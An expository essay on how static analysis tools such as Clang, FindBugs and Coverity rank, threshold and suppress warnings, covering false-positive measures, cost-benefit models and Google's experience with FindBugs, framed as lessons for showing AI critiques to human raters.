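# Ranking and filtering warnings in static analysis tools, and the lessons for AI critiques shown to human raters

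## Warnings, false positives and the decision to show one

A static analysis tool inspects a program's source code without running it. It looks for code that could lead to a crash, a security hole or some other fault, and prints a warning (also called an alert, alarm, issue or finding) for each suspect place. The part of the tool that looks for one kind of fault is called a checker. Companies such as Google and Facebook routinely run these tools on proposed code changes. Many of the warnings are wrong, and many of the correct ones concern faults that nobody thinks are worth fixing, so somebody has to decide which warnings a programmer should see.

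AI developers now face a similar decision about whether to show AI critiques to raters, the people who judge a model's outputs, often to produce data for training or evaluating it. In a critique, a model points out flaws in the output being judged. Like a warning, a critique can be mistaken or trivial, and checking it takes the rater's time.

### How a tool comes to be wrong

The function below is a variant of an example in LLVM's *FAQ and How to Deal with Common False Positives*. LLVM is the open-source project behind the Clang Static Analyzer, a tool for C and related languages.

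```c
int average(int total, int length) {
    int count = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < length; i++)
        count += 1;
    return total / count;
}
```

The analyzer traces possible paths through this function without running it, so it has no value for `length`. It cannot determine whether `i < length` holds at the loop condition, so it considers both entering the loop and skipping it. On the path that skips the loop, `count` is still 0 at the last line, and the analyzer warns of a division by zero.

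Whether that warning is right depends on facts outside the function. If a caller passes in a length of 0, the program will crash. If every caller passes a positive number, the warning is false, and the programmer may know this. Writing `assert(length > 0)` above the loop gives the analyzer the missing fact, so it drops the path that skips the loop and the warning disappears.

If the loop condition used the fixed number 100 instead of `length`, the analyzer would give no warning about a real fault just after the loop. By default, as of early 2025, it gave up on any path that went through the same piece of code more than a few times, so its analysis of that function would never get past the loop to the faulty line. *Loop handling improvement plans*, a post by one of the tool's developers, works through such a case.

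Better engineering can reduce false warnings and missed faults, but not eliminate them. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2024) starts from a result that goes back to Alan Turing and Henry Rice, that no algorithm can answer any nontrivial question about program behaviour correctly for every program. A tool therefore has to approximate. It raises false warnings when it allows for behaviour that can never happen, and misses faults when it leaves out behaviour that can. Practical tools do some of each, partly to save time, because the number of paths through even a simple procedure grows exponentially with the number of conditions.

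Tuning therefore tends to reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. Nagy (2025), in *[clang] bb27d5e*, stopped the Clang analyzer from assuming a third pass through any loop whose condition it could not evaluate. That assumption had produced more than 100 false warnings in FFmpeg, a video-processing project with many loops over only two or three items. However, the analyzer can now miss a real overrun on a third pass. A month later, Nagy (2025), in *[clang] edbc1fb*, added an option, off by default, to assume that such loops run at least once. Turning it on would remove the division warning above whether or not that warning was correct, and Nagy acknowledges that the option removes some true warnings along with the false ones.

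### Counting the errors

A false positive is a warning about a fault that is not there, and a false negative is a fault that the tool misses. Precision is the share of warnings that are right, and recall is the share of real faults that the tool reports. *Measuring the Value of Static Analysis Tool Deployments*, from the toolmaker GrammaTech, points out that either measure is trivial to perfect alone, since a program that declares every line defective has perfect recall and one that never reports anything raises no false alarms.

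Precision also depends on how common faults are in the code, which toolmakers don't control. If 20 of 1,000 code locations are faulty, and a checker flags 90% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones, it will produce 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones, a precision of about 27%.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty locations | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound locations | 49 | 931 | 980 |
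| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The checker makes few mistakes per location, yet 49 of its 67 warnings, or 73%, are false. Sound code is so much more plentiful than faulty code that even a small error rate on it produces more false warnings than true ones. To bring the false share down to 10% with the same recall, the checker could give only 2 false warnings across the 980 sound locations, an error rate of about 0.2%. The false share also rises as faults are repaired. If programmers fixed half of them and ran the unchanged checker again, about 85% of its warnings would be false.

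Either 5% or 73% could be called the "false-positive rate". Statisticians mean the 5%, the share of sound cases that the test wrongly flags. People who work on static analysis usually mean the 73%, the share of warnings that are false, which is one minus precision. They have a practical reason for this, since the statistician's figure requires a count of sound places, and nobody can say whether to count lines, functions or paths. Counting lines would give a far lower rate than counting functions, even though the programmer would see the same warnings.

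Papers use "false-positive rate" in different senses. In statistics, it means the share of non-vulnerable cases that a tool wrongly flags. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analyzers, found 9 papers that report this rate, 43 that report precision, and 182 that report only a count of the vulnerabilities found. *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems* (2026) gives a false-positive rate of 22.2%, meaning that 22.2% of 360 sampled findings were false. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study at Tencent, uses the same sense and reports a rate above 90%. From here on, "false-positive rate" means the share of warnings that are false.

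All these measures are hard to obtain. Measuring recall requires knowing how many faults the code contains, including the ones nobody has found. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* adds that even the false-positive rate is difficult to establish in a large codebase, because people would have to judge every report while the code kept changing. Companies have therefore started measuring what developers do with a warning, which is easier to log.

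An effective false positive, a term from Google, is a warning on which the developer took no positive action, whether or not it was technically correct. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* explains how this differs from the ordinary definition. A mistaken warning doesn't count if the developer changes the code anyway because the change makes it clearer, but a warning about a real fault does count if the developer doesn't understand the message and moves on. Google's book on its engineering practice also includes correct but unimportant warnings, since developers react to them in the same way. The measure is a good guide to what developers will tolerate but a poorer guide to what they ought to do, because a serious fault that everybody ignores counts against the tool.

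Researchers call a warning actionable if a developer would act on it. Because they mostly cannot watch developers at work, they usually infer this from the code's history. In *Pre-trained Model-based Actionable Warning Identification* (2024), a warning is actionable if it disappears in a later version through a related code change, and unactionable if it persists. The change must be related because warnings also vanish when someone deletes or rewrites the surrounding code for another purpose. *Actionable Warning Is Not Enough* (2025) shows one such case that earlier methods mistook for a repair. Human annotators reviewed 1,357 vanished warnings for *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools* (2022) and judged only 47% of them actionable.

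### Four ways to control what people see

After a tool has produced its warnings, a team can limit what people see without changing the analysis. Ranking puts the most promising warnings first and lets the reader decide where to stop. Thresholding hides every warning that scores below a cutoff. Suppression hides particular warnings or all warnings from one checker. Capping sets a maximum number of warnings to show.

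The code-hosting service GitHub uses several of these at once. Its analysis tool CodeQL has a default set of highly precise checks and an extended set that adds checks of slightly lower precision and severity, so the user can choose between two thresholds, each applied to whole checks. When a run produces too many results, GitHub keeps only the 5,000 most severe, which combines a ranking with a cap. Suppression tends to be more local. A programmer using Clang can mark one line so that the analyzer reports nothing there, although LLVM recommends first trying to give the analyzer the missing fact, for example with an `assert` statement.

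These controls fail in different ways. A cap improves precision only if the warnings are ranked well. Ten warnings drawn at random from the 67 in the example would include two or three true ones, the same proportion as the full list. A threshold can raise precision, but only if the score separates good warnings from bad, and it hides real faults that score low. Suppression can continue to hide warnings after the code has changed and the reason for suppressing them no longer applies. Ranking discards nothing, but if a reader stops after the first page, the effect is the same as a cap.

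### The expected value of a warning

Where should a team draw the line? The simplest answer compares two options. If the tool hides a warning, nothing is gained or spent. If it shows the warning, someone spends a cost C on checking it, whatever the outcome. With probability p the warning deserves action, and acting brings a benefit B, net of the work of making the repair. The expected gain from showing it is p × B − C, so the team should show the warning whenever

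**p × B > C**, or equivalently **p > C / B**.

Suppose a warning takes 5 minutes to check and a good one saves 60 minutes of later trouble. Checking then breaks even if 5/60, or 1 in 12, of the warnings are good, so the rule allows showing warnings even when nearly 92% of them are useless. The checker in the table is well above the break-even point. Going through all 67 of its warnings takes 335 minutes, and the 18 good ones save 1,080 minutes.

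Companies set far stricter limits. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, an account of the commercial tool Coverity, reports that more than 30% false positives easily causes problems, and Google allows at most 10% effective false positives among warnings in code review. If a check takes 5 minutes, the rule gives those limits only when a good warning is worth about 7 minutes in Coverity's case and under 6 in Google's. Those values seem too low for faults that can crash a program.

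Longer checking times do not close the gap between the break-even rule and the companies' limits. The average time to check a warning is about 10 minutes according to GrammaTech and 10 to 20 minutes in the Tencent study. At 20 minutes, the break-even point rises to a 1 in 3 chance that the warning is right, which still allows 67% of warnings to be useless. The companies' limits are averages over many warnings, while the rule applies to each warning separately, but this difference does little to explain the gap. The rule would accept a checker even if each of its warnings had only a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

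In GrammaTech's experience, users almost always prefer a setting that finds 40 real faults with 10 false positives to one that finds 50 with 50. The longer list has 50 extra warnings, 10 of them real. If each warning takes 5 minutes to check and each real fault found saves 60, the extra warnings take 250 minutes to check and save 600. The rule of weighing checking time against time saved therefore favours the longer list, even though users usually reject it.

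So the rule must omit something. It may be wrong to treat each warning separately, because a bad warning may also lower the attention that people give to later ones. The Coverity account describes a spiral in which distrust leads people to dismiss real faults as false, and each dismissal deepens the distrust. If D is the later benefit lost because of one bad warning, the condition for showing a warning becomes p × B − C − (1 − p) × D > 0, and the break-even point rises to (C + D) / (B + D).

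With the same 5 and 60 minutes, a 30% limit on bad warnings makes sense if D is about 123 minutes, and a 10% limit if D is about 490. One bad warning would therefore have to make a developer overlook about two later good ones to justify Coverity's 30% limit, and about nine to justify Google's 10%. Nine is a lot, but it is more plausible if a bad warning usually makes people stop using the tool altogether, since they then miss every good warning it would have given them.

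GrammaTech modelled a related effect and reached a different conclusion. It assumed that the lower a tool's precision, the less likely a person is to recognise a true warning as true. In the simplest version, the chance of recognition equals the precision. If the code contains 100 faults, people using a tool with 60% recall and 50% precision would find 30 of them. They would find 24 with a more cautious tool (30% recall, 80% precision) and 9 or 10 with an indiscriminate one (95% recall, 10% precision). GrammaTech concluded that users should tolerate many more false positives than they like to. The company sells an analyzer, and it assumed how steeply attention falls instead of measuring it, but the model does show that fading attention need not lead to a limit of 10% or even 30% on false positives.

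Other explanations could account for the same gap. B may be much smaller than it looks if most real faults never do harm. C may be larger if a warning interrupts other work and the developer needs time to get back to it. The person who bears C may also not be the one who gets B. Lost attention is therefore a hypothesis for the cases to test. If it is correct, the same good warning should get less attention after a run of bad ones than after a run of good ones, which the other explanations don't predict. If interruption is the main problem, showing the same warnings at a better moment should change how developers respond, even though the warnings' precision stays the same.

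## FindBugs at Google: warnings judged real but left unfixed

One possible reason for companies' strict limits on bad warnings is that most real faults never do harm, so a correct warning is less valuable than it seems. Google's experience with FindBugs is good evidence for this. FindBugs is a free analyzer for Java programs that William Pugh and David Hovemeyer developed at the University of Maryland. From 2006, Google tried three ways of getting its engineers to act on the tool's warnings, and all three failed. In a company-wide review in 2009, engineers favoured a fix in 77% of their verdicts, but closed bug reports show fixes for only 16% of the reviewed warnings.

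### How FindBugs chooses what to report

FindBugs looks for bug patterns, forms of code that are usually mistakes. Its developers start from a real bug and write the simplest detector (their word for a checker) that finds others like it, often within hours, as Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues explain in *Using Static Analysis to Find Bugs* (2008). They wrote one detector, for functions that always call themselves, after some first-year students had trouble with Java constructors. It then found five such functions in a single build of Sun's Java Development Kit (JDK), including this one:

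```java
public String foundType() {
    return this.foundType();
}
```

The programmer meant to return the stored value `foundType`, but the extra parentheses make the function call itself repeatedly until the program runs out of room for pending calls and fails.

FindBugs leaves out much of what heavier tools report. It mostly avoids warnings like Clang's about division by zero, which depended on a path that might never occur. It warns about a null pointer error (an attempt to use an object that isn't there) only if some statement or branch is certain to fail once the program reaches it. As of 2008 it didn't check for array overruns.

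This caution kept mistaken warnings rare, at least in the JDK. Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues, in *Evaluating Static Analysis Defect Warnings On Production Software*, went through 379 warnings about correctness in the official release of Java 6:

| Judgment | Warnings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the analysis | 5 | 1% |
| Impossible in practice, or little or no effect | 160 | 42% |
| Some effect on what the program does | 176 | 46% |
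| Substantial effect | 38 | 10% |

The false-positive rate was therefore about 1% if only mistaken analysis counts, and 44% if harmless faults count too. Some of the harmless faults were deliberate, because the programmer had used an illegal operation to stop the program at that point. Others were in code that had already detected a problem and was about to report an error, so a second error made little difference. The tool's developers and their colleagues at Google made these judgments, and they acknowledged that other reviewers would classify some warnings differently.

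The FindBugs developers aimed for users to want to fix at least half of the warnings. Google's later limit for code review was much stricter, at 10% effective false positives. The FindBugs documentation says that fewer than half of the tool's warnings are false in practice.

FindBugs originally gave each warning a high, medium or low priority and hid the low ones by default. Each detector set priorities by its own rules, so they were comparable only within one bug pattern. A high-priority null pointer warning was more likely to be a real bug than a medium-priority one, but it could matter less than a medium-priority warning about something else. Users misread the label as a measure of importance, and the project renamed it "confidence" in version 2.

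The project added a rank from 1 to 20 so that warnings could be compared across patterns. The release notes for FindBugs 2 label ranks 1–4 "scariest", 5–9 "scary", 10–14 "troubling" and 15–20 "of concern". Warnings that users should not see are ranked above 20, so the rank also serves as a threshold for what to show. Pugh's 2012 talk, *Effective use of FindBugs in large software development efforts*, describes the scariest faults as those most likely to change a program's behaviour significantly and stealthily.

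That emphasis on stealth explains why the function that calls itself forever gets only rank 9. The first test that calls it will fail. A lookup that can never succeed gets rank 1, and a variant of one of Pugh's examples shows why:

```java
Set<Short> recent = new HashSet<>();
for (short day = 1; day <= 100; day++) {
    recent.add(day);
    recent.remove(day - 1);
}
```

Each pass adds a number to the set and should remove the previous one, leaving one number at the end. But the set holds `Short` values, and Java computes `day - 1` as an `Integer`, which it never treats as equal to a `Short`. The removals therefore do nothing, so the set ends up with 100 numbers. The program gives no error message and may go on working with wrong data for years.

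Google's engineers had acted on these two patterns in the opposite order. In data that Ayewah and colleagues collected over six months from 2006, before the rank existed, developers had fixed 30 of 31 infinite recursions and none of 7 mismatches between a container and the type of the object passed to it. Seven is a small sample, but a function that calls itself forever is obviously wrong to anyone who reads it, while the second fault takes a paragraph to explain. A rank based on possible harm doesn't reflect how easy a fault is to recognize.

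### Dashboard, bug reports and review comments

Google's first attempt, in 2006, was a dashboard. FindBugs ran over the company's Java code every night and stored its warnings in a database that engineers could browse on a web page, but few did. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* attributes this to the page being outside the engineers' normal work, and adds that they had trouble telling new warnings from old ones. The early database couldn't match warnings across versions of a file, so it kept listing faults that someone had already fixed. Ayewah and colleagues, two of whom ran the effort at Google, thought these stale warnings put developers off more than false positives did.

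In the second attempt, two engineers spent half their time reading the warnings and filing bug reports for the significant ones. They began with the patterns they thought important, then switched to those whose warnings had least often proved false and whose faults developers had most often fixed. *Using FindBugs On Production Software* (Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues, 2007) reports that by the autumn of 2007 the team had reviewed 1,307 warnings and filed 938 as bugs. Developers had fixed 651 of these, which is 69% of the bugs filed and half of the warnings reviewed.

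Those results suggest that developers will act on warnings that a knowledgeable person has picked out. But that person had to read every warning, and filing a report often took more work than fixing the code. The team concluded that the service could not keep up with Google's growth.

The third attempt moved the warnings into code review, where a second engineer must approve each change before it enters the codebase. From 2007, FindBugs posted its warnings as comments beside the code, visible to both author and reviewer. Users could mark a warning as false and hide comments below a confidence level they chose. This went well at first. More than 200 people confirmed or suppressed thousands of warnings in six months, and Ayewah and colleagues concluded in 2008 that developers would fix FindBugs warnings that fit smoothly into their workflow.

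Google dropped the integration when it replaced its review software in 2011. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* gives two main reasons: users had lost confidence in the tool because of effective false positives, and the personal settings meant that people working on the same code saw different warnings. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues write in *Tricorder* that, because of the second problem, developers would clear up one kind of warning, find that teammates were still adding new cases, and stop using the tool. They also mention results that were late or out of date because the system could not handle the volume. The 2011 date doesn't quite fit with Pugh's 2012 talk, which describes FindBugs as "finally turned on" at Google as a check before code is submitted. By 2014, only 35 developers at Google used FindBugs from the command line, and 20 of them used it just once.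 Tricorder, a platform that runs many analyzers, succeeded it in code review. FindBugs had its last release in March 2015. Volunteers continue it as SpotBugs, for which ecosyste.ms, an index of software packages, listed a new release in autumn 2026.

Similar warnings got far more attention once they appeared during code review instead of on a dashboard, which suggests that timing matters. But between the two attempts the team also learned to track warnings across versions and to favour patterns that developers fixed, so timing may not explain the whole difference. The later decline fits the idea that bad warnings reduce the attention developers give to good ones, but Google published no figures on whether the same good warning got less attention in 2011 than in 2008. The inconsistent settings and the delays may also have contributed to the decline.

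### The fixit of May 2009

A fixit is a Google tradition in which engineers across the company set aside a few days for one specific problem. The FindBugs fixit took place while the review comments were running, but Google's later account lists it under the second attempt because it produced so many bug reports. Ayewah and Pugh (2010) analysed the results in *The Google FindBugs Fixit*.

The organisers wanted to know which warnings engineers would choose to fix. FindBugs had produced 9,473 warnings, and the fixit concentrated on the roughly 4,000 with the highest confidence. For each warning they reviewed, engineers picked a verdict such as "must fix", "should fix", "mostly harmless" or "not a bug". They could then file a bug report or change the code themselves. Engineers could not see other people's verdicts on a warning before entering their own, according to FindBugs' *Find Bugs in Java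 Programs*, so agreement between reviewers was not just copying.

More than 700 engineers ran the tool, and 282 entered reviews. Of those reviews, 77% recommended a fix.

| Stage | Warnings | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by FindBugs | 9,473 | |
| Reviewed by at least one engineer | 3,954 | 100% |
| Led to a bug report | 1,746 | 44% |
| Bug report marked fixed | 640 | 16% |

The 77% and the 16% have different denominators. The 77% is a share of more than 8,000 reviews, and many of the scariest warnings received more than ten reviews each. If those warnings also drew the most votes for a fix, a typical reviewer would want fewer than 77% of the *warnings* fixed. The reviewers were also the minority of participants who recorded an opinion, and they may have been more enthusiastic about the tool than their colleagues.

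A large gap remains even so, partly because fixing a bug takes more work than judging that it should be fixed. A reviewer can choose "should fix" in a moment, but somebody then has to understand the code, change it, test it and get the change approved. At the time of the count, developers had fixed 37% of the bugs filed during the fixit, compared with 69% of those that the two triage engineers had filed in 2006 and 2007. The triage engineers were more selective about what they filed, and developers had longer to respond to those bugs, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

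### What the rank could and could not predict

Ayewah and Pugh also used the reviews to check the 1–20 rank against human judgment. Because rank 1 is the scariest, a good rank should correlate negatively with "must fix" verdicts. The correlation was −0.93 when they grouped the warnings by rank, but it was weak when they grouped them by bug pattern, and there was almost none for single warnings.

All three results can be true of the same data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every rank has the same large number of warnings, and that the share engineers call "must fix" falls in a straight line from 40% at rank 1 to 20% at rank 20. The correlation between rank and that share is exactly −1. If each warning is instead scored separately, 1 for "must fix" and 0 otherwise, the correlation between rank and score is only about −0.13, because most of the variation is between warnings of the same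 rank, which averaging removes.

The difference matters to anyone who has to choose between two warnings. With the same invented numbers, take one at random from each end of the scale:

- In 32% of such pairs, only the rank 1 warning is a "must fix".
- In 12%, only the rank 20 warning is.
- In the other 56%, both are or neither is, so the rank makes no difference.

That is the widest gap on the scale. The shares for rank 1 and rank 2 differ by about one percentage point, so choosing between them by rank is barely better than tossing a coin.

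So a rank like this is useful for decisions about large batches, such as which band to show first or where to put a default cutoff. For example, Pugh reported in his talk that engineers called warnings of rank 1–12 worth fixing 81% of the time. But the rank is a poor basis for telling a developer that one warning deserves more effort than the next one on the page. An accurately reported correlation of −0.93 can still mislead readers into thinking that the tool sorts individual warnings well.

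The rank's weak match with verdicts on single warnings may be partly due to noise in the verdicts. Reviewed warnings had about two reviews each on average, and many must have had just one. Even an ideal rank would only loosely match one person's choice between "must fix" and "should fix". Noise doesn't explain the weak result by pattern as easily, since common patterns had many reviews each. The likelier problem there is that the rank reflected the tool developers' view of how harmful a kind of fault could be, while Google's engineers had different concerns or knew more about where the code ran.

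The two triage engineers had instead ordered patterns by how often Google's own developers had fixed them. That method still gives every warning from one pattern the same score. Distinguishing between those warnings requires facts about the particular piece of code. Ruthruff, Penix and colleagues trained statistical models on such facts in *Predicting Accurate and Actionable Static Analysis Warnings*.

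### Was it 16% or 53%?

The 16% includes only warnings whose bug reports somebody had marked as fixed. When Ayewah and Pugh also counted warnings that had disappeared from the code, the fix rate was about 53%.

Closed reports clearly miss many repairs. Engineers had little reason to file a report when they could fix the line in less time, and people forget to close reports. According to the project's summary from soon after the event, more than 1,100 warnings had already disappeared, but only 600 bug reports were marked fixed. A single report may have covered several warnings, which would account for some of the difference.

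Counting disappearances, by contrast, overstates deliberate repairs, because unrelated edits also make warnings vanish. Ayewah and colleagues had checked this by hand before the fixit. Of 53 warnings that vanished between builds of the JDK while the file containing them remained, 37 (70%) were removed by a small change aimed at the fault. In Glassfish, a Java server project that ran FindBugs every night, the figure was 50 of 58 (86%). If the same shares held at Google, deliberate repairs would account for between 37% and 46% of the warnings instead of 53%. This is only a rough estimate, since the projects differ and a fixit is an unusual week.

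Reading thousands of code changes by hand is slow, so the FindBugs developers built noise detectors as a control. A noise detector flags places in the code, such as particular method calls, whether or not anything is wrong there. Nobody has a reason to fix these places, so when a noise warning disappears, ordinary changes to the code must have removed it. The share of noise warnings that disappear is an estimate of the share of real warnings that would have disappeared even if nobody had tried to fix them.

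If a share *d* of real warnings disappears over some period, and a share *n* of noise warnings does, the share that went for a reason connected with the fault is roughly

**(d − n) / (1 − n)**.

The subtraction removes the chance disappearances, and the division accounts for warnings that were fixed but would otherwise have disappeared by chance. With *d* at 53% and a made-up *n* of 20%, the result is about 41%.

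The method relies on real and noise warnings appearing in code that changes equally often. That may not hold, because real warnings are often in code that nobody tests or runs, which people may also rarely edit. Noise detectors also can't show whether the tool prompted a repair. The JDK's developers had no policy of reviewing FindBugs warnings, and they made many of their targeted repairs when the tool was still primitive and did not report many of those faults. They had evidently found those some other way. In Glassfish, only 17 of the 50 targeted changes came with a note that mentioned FindBugs.

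The 16% is therefore best treated as a lower bound on repairs, and the 53% as roughly an upper bound. Either way, a large share of the issues engineers had said they wanted fixed remained when Ayewah and Pugh counted.

### The survivor effect

FindBugs found thousands of serious errors in Google's code, places where the program could never do what its author intended. Most had been there for months or years. Pugh and colleagues at Google looked for any that were causing noticeable trouble in production and found none, and Pugh's explanation starts from this result.

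Google's engineers call this the survivor effect. Programmers introduce both harmful and harmless faults, but they fix mostly the harmful ones, because those are more likely to cause test failures, get caught in code review or draw complaints from users. By the time anyone runs an analyzer on the old code, nearly all the remaining faults are harmless.

Suppose a checker could find 100 faults in newly written code, 40 of them harmful. Testing and use remove 36 of the harmful faults and 6 of the 60 harmless ones. Running the checker on the old code then finds 58 faults, of which 4 are harmful. The harmful share has dropped from 40% to 7%, although every warning is still correct and the checker hasn't changed. In the earlier break-even rule, the average benefit B of acting on a warning has fallen sharply, and making the tool more accurate would not restore it.

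One early study suggests how low B can be. Ayewah and colleagues report that Stefan Wagner and others compared successive versions of software and found 91 warnings that had disappeared, only 4 of which matched a problem that had caused a failure in use. If a warning takes 5 minutes to check and preventing those failures is the only benefit, preventing each one would have to save nearly two hours to make up for the checking. Many failures do waste that much time. But this estimate leaves out the time needed for repairs and assumes that every warning is right.

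Google's surveys support the same conclusion. When the company turned a check into a compiler error, which stops a program from building until somebody fixes the fault, it surveyed developers who had just run into the error. They said 74% of the faults were real problems and 6% were critical. Developers who had received a proposed fix for the same kind of fault in existing code said 21% were real problems and none were critical. Some of that difference may come from the situation rather than the faults, since a developer whose program won't build has more reason to think the problem is real.

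Old code is also harder to change, which lowers the fix rate even when the fault matters. In the 2006–07 data from Google, the bugs that developers had fixed were 5 months old on average, and those still open were 9 months old. The author of old code may have moved to another project, and the code itself may be due for replacement. Repairs are also risky, and Pugh cites estimates that 5–30% of bug fixes are incomplete or wrong. He advised that a mistake that has caused no trouble in two years may be best left alone, especially if no tests cover it.

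The fixit is therefore weak evidence of how valuable FindBugs would have been on new code. Google's engineers had already removed some harmful faults, perhaps after hours of debugging, that the tool could have reported the day they were written.

The argument assumes that harmful faults get noticed, but some don't. Nathaniel Ayewah's dissertation, *Static Analysis in Practice*, makes an exception for certain subtle security, performance and concurrency faults that are hard to detect without static analysis. A security hole can exist for years without affecting ordinary users, until an attacker looks for it. Two years in production without trouble is therefore no evidence that such a fault is harmless. A fault that has had no effect can also start causing failures when circumstances change, for instance when another team starts calling a previously unused function.

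The harm a mistake can do also depends on the programming language. Java checks each use of memory as the program runs, so using a null pointer or going past the end of an array raises an exception that the program can often handle. In C the same mistakes can corrupt data or let an attacker in, and Ayewah and colleagues argue that no such mistake is harmless if it can happen. They cite an outside evaluation that judged 64% of the warnings from Coverity, then used mainly on C and C++, very likely to result in faults.

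## Coverity: ranking reports and keeping users' trust

FindBugs kept false warnings rare by looking mostly for code that was obviously wrong. Coverity follows possible paths through a program and across function calls, so it can find deeper faults but can also produce false warnings in more ways. It grew out of research at Stanford, where Dawson Engler's group dealt with false warnings by ranking the tool's reports. Engler's former students began selling the tool in 2002 and found that customers cared at least as much about understanding the warnings and getting the same ones every time.

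### Ranking by how often code obeys a rule

The Stanford group wanted to catch violations of rules that nobody had written down. An operating system has thousands of these rules. For example, code must hold a particular lock while it changes a particular variable. (A lock keeps other parts of the program from touching the same data.) In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, Engler, Chen and colleagues inferred the rules from the code itself. If a call to `spin_unlock` follows a call to `spin_lock` 999 times out of 1,000, the two probably belong together and the exception is probably a bug. If the two calls appear together only once, the pairing may be a coincidence.

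To score each candidate rule, they used the z statistic for proportions:

**z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) / n)**

Here *n* is the number of places where the code could obey or break the rule, *e* is the number where it obeys, and *p₀* is the share to expect, which they usually set at 0.9. The result is the distance between the observed share and 90%, measured in standard errors. Suppose the code obeys one rule in 49 places out of 50 and another in 1 place out of 10:

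- 49 of 50: (0.98 − 0.90) / 0.042 = **+1.9**
- 1 of 10: (0.10 − 0.90) / 0.095 = **−8.4**

The one violation of the first rule goes near the top of the list, and the nine violations of the second go to the bottom. The score also rises with the amount of evidence. A rule that holds in 490 of 500 places scores +6.0, although 49 of 50 is the same share.

The group had first treated every rule that scored above a cutoff as certain and reported all violations together. A low cutoff produced too many false positives, and a high one left nothing interesting. Ranking the violations removed the need to choose a cutoff, because the group could read from the top and stop when too many were false.

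In that work, a very low score meant that the supposed rule was probably a coincidence. *Z-Ranking* (Kremenek and Engler, 2003) applied similar reasoning to mistakes in the analysis. If a rule is sound but a checker reports violations at almost every place it checks, the checker is probably analyzing the code incorrectly. In Linux 2.4.1, for example, one checker couldn't handle a lock that the same code may safely take twice, and it produced 14 false warnings in a single USB driver file.

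However, a programmer who doesn't know a rule will also break it repeatedly. Linux forbids calling a function that may have to wait while interrupts are disabled, and the Stanford group found single functions with 17, 23 and 28 real violations. A score based on the share of violations would rank these real errors low, along with the checker's false reports.

### Reordering after each verdict

Judging one of the 14 false warnings would have settled the other 13, and the same is true of the 28 real ones. *Correlation Exploitation in Error Ranking* (Kremenek, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2004) presents Feedback-Rank, an algorithm that uses this kind of correlation. It groups reports by function, file and directory, and estimates the probability that each report is real. The user judges the most probable one, and the algorithm recalculates the other probabilities and sorts the list again. When the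 top reports' probabilities are within 0.01 of each other, it picks the report whose verdict would give the most information about the rest, so a report that shares its groups with many others goes ahead of an isolated one.

A simplified calculation that groups reports only by function shows how a verdict on one report changes the estimates for others. The model for Linux put 62% of functions in a good group, where an average of 97% of reports were real, and 38% in a bad group, where an average of 26% were real.

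- Before any verdict, the chance that a report is real is 0.62 × 0.97 + 0.38 × 0.26, or about 70%.
- If the first report in a function proves real, the chance that the function is in the good group rises from 62% to 86%, and the chance that the next report is real rises to 87%.
- If the first report proves false, the chance that the function is in the good group drops to 6%, and the next report has only a 30% chance of being real.

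The raw data showed a slightly stronger effect. System X is a commercial program of about 800,000 lines that the researchers did not name.

| What the user knows | Chance that a report is real, Linux | Same, System X |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 65% | 52% |
| Another report in the function is real | 91% | 94% |
| Another report in the function is false | 22% | 28% |

Only 35% of reports in either system shared a function with another report, so the jump from 65% to 91% applies only to those. Most reports shared a file with another (70% in Linux), but reports in the same file agreed less often. The algorithm therefore combines all three groupings.

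Kremenek and colleagues reported that Feedback-Rank cut the average number of false positives a user reads before reaching each real fault by a factor of 2 to 8 compared with random order. They tested it on reports from Linux and System X that they had already classified by hand. With a quarter of the verdicts known in advance, the average improvement was a factor of 2 to 3, or 3 to 4 when they tuned the model on the same reports it had to rank. The improvements of 6 to 8 came from one checker for locking mistakes, which had 7 real reports and 29 false ones left to rank. For that checker, the first ten reports contained an average of 5.4 real faults with Feedback-Rank and 1.9 in random order. The difference was smaller for a Linux null pointer checker, at 8.2 and 7.2, because ranking can't help much when most reports are real, and this checker had 92 real reports and 35 false ones.

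Random order is also a weak baseline, and the experiment didn't compare Feedback-Rank with z-ranking. No users took part, because the researchers replayed their own verdicts and treated them as correct. Coverity's customers, by contrast, often mistook true reports for false ones. Each such mistake would lower the other reports in the same function, from 70% to 30% in the simplified example.

### What customers would put up with

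By December 2009 Coverity had about 700 customers. It won many of them through a trial in which an engineer ran the tool on a company's code, often millions of lines, and presented the results within hours, with no time to remove the bad reports first. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, the source of the 30% danger level, also gives Coverity's target of less than 20% false positives in "stable" checkers. When the staff had to choose, they usually preferred raising fewer false positives to finding more bugs.

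*A couple billion lines of code later*, an earlier talk by Chou, Chelf and colleagues, gives the same two figures with an exception. Some users, particularly those who worked in security, accepted 70% or more. That fits the break-even rule, since a missed security hole can do far more harm than an ordinary crash and so justifies more checking.

People tended to dismiss the tool if the first three or so reports were false, so the order of the reports could decide whether a customer trusted it, even when the overall false-positive rate stayed the same. If errors were independent, a tool with a 20% false-positive rate would open with three false reports in only 1 trial out of 125. But false positives cluster. At the 35% rate in the Linux data, independent errors would produce three false reports in a row about 4% of the time. Based on the clustering figures, the chance would be roughly 16% if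 all three reports came from the same function.

Some false positives also did more damage than others. A silly one made customers think the tool was stupid. It also embarrassed the employee who had argued for buying the tool, and that employee often had rivals in the company. Andy Chou, one of Coverity's founders, warns in *Static Analysis Tools in Industry* (2011) that a single silly-looking mistake can destroy a tool's credibility.

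### True reports that people called false

Programmers rejected correct reports too. One of Coverity's reports pointed out that the body of a loop like this could never run:

```c
for (i = 1; i < 0; i++) {
    /* never reached */
}
```

One programmer called a report about a loop that never ran a false positive, claiming that a loop always runs at least once. The loop's counter started at 1 and the loop was to continue only while the counter was less than 0. C tests that condition before the first pass, so the body never ran. Another programmer wrongly insisted that the C standard allows writing one element past the end of an array.

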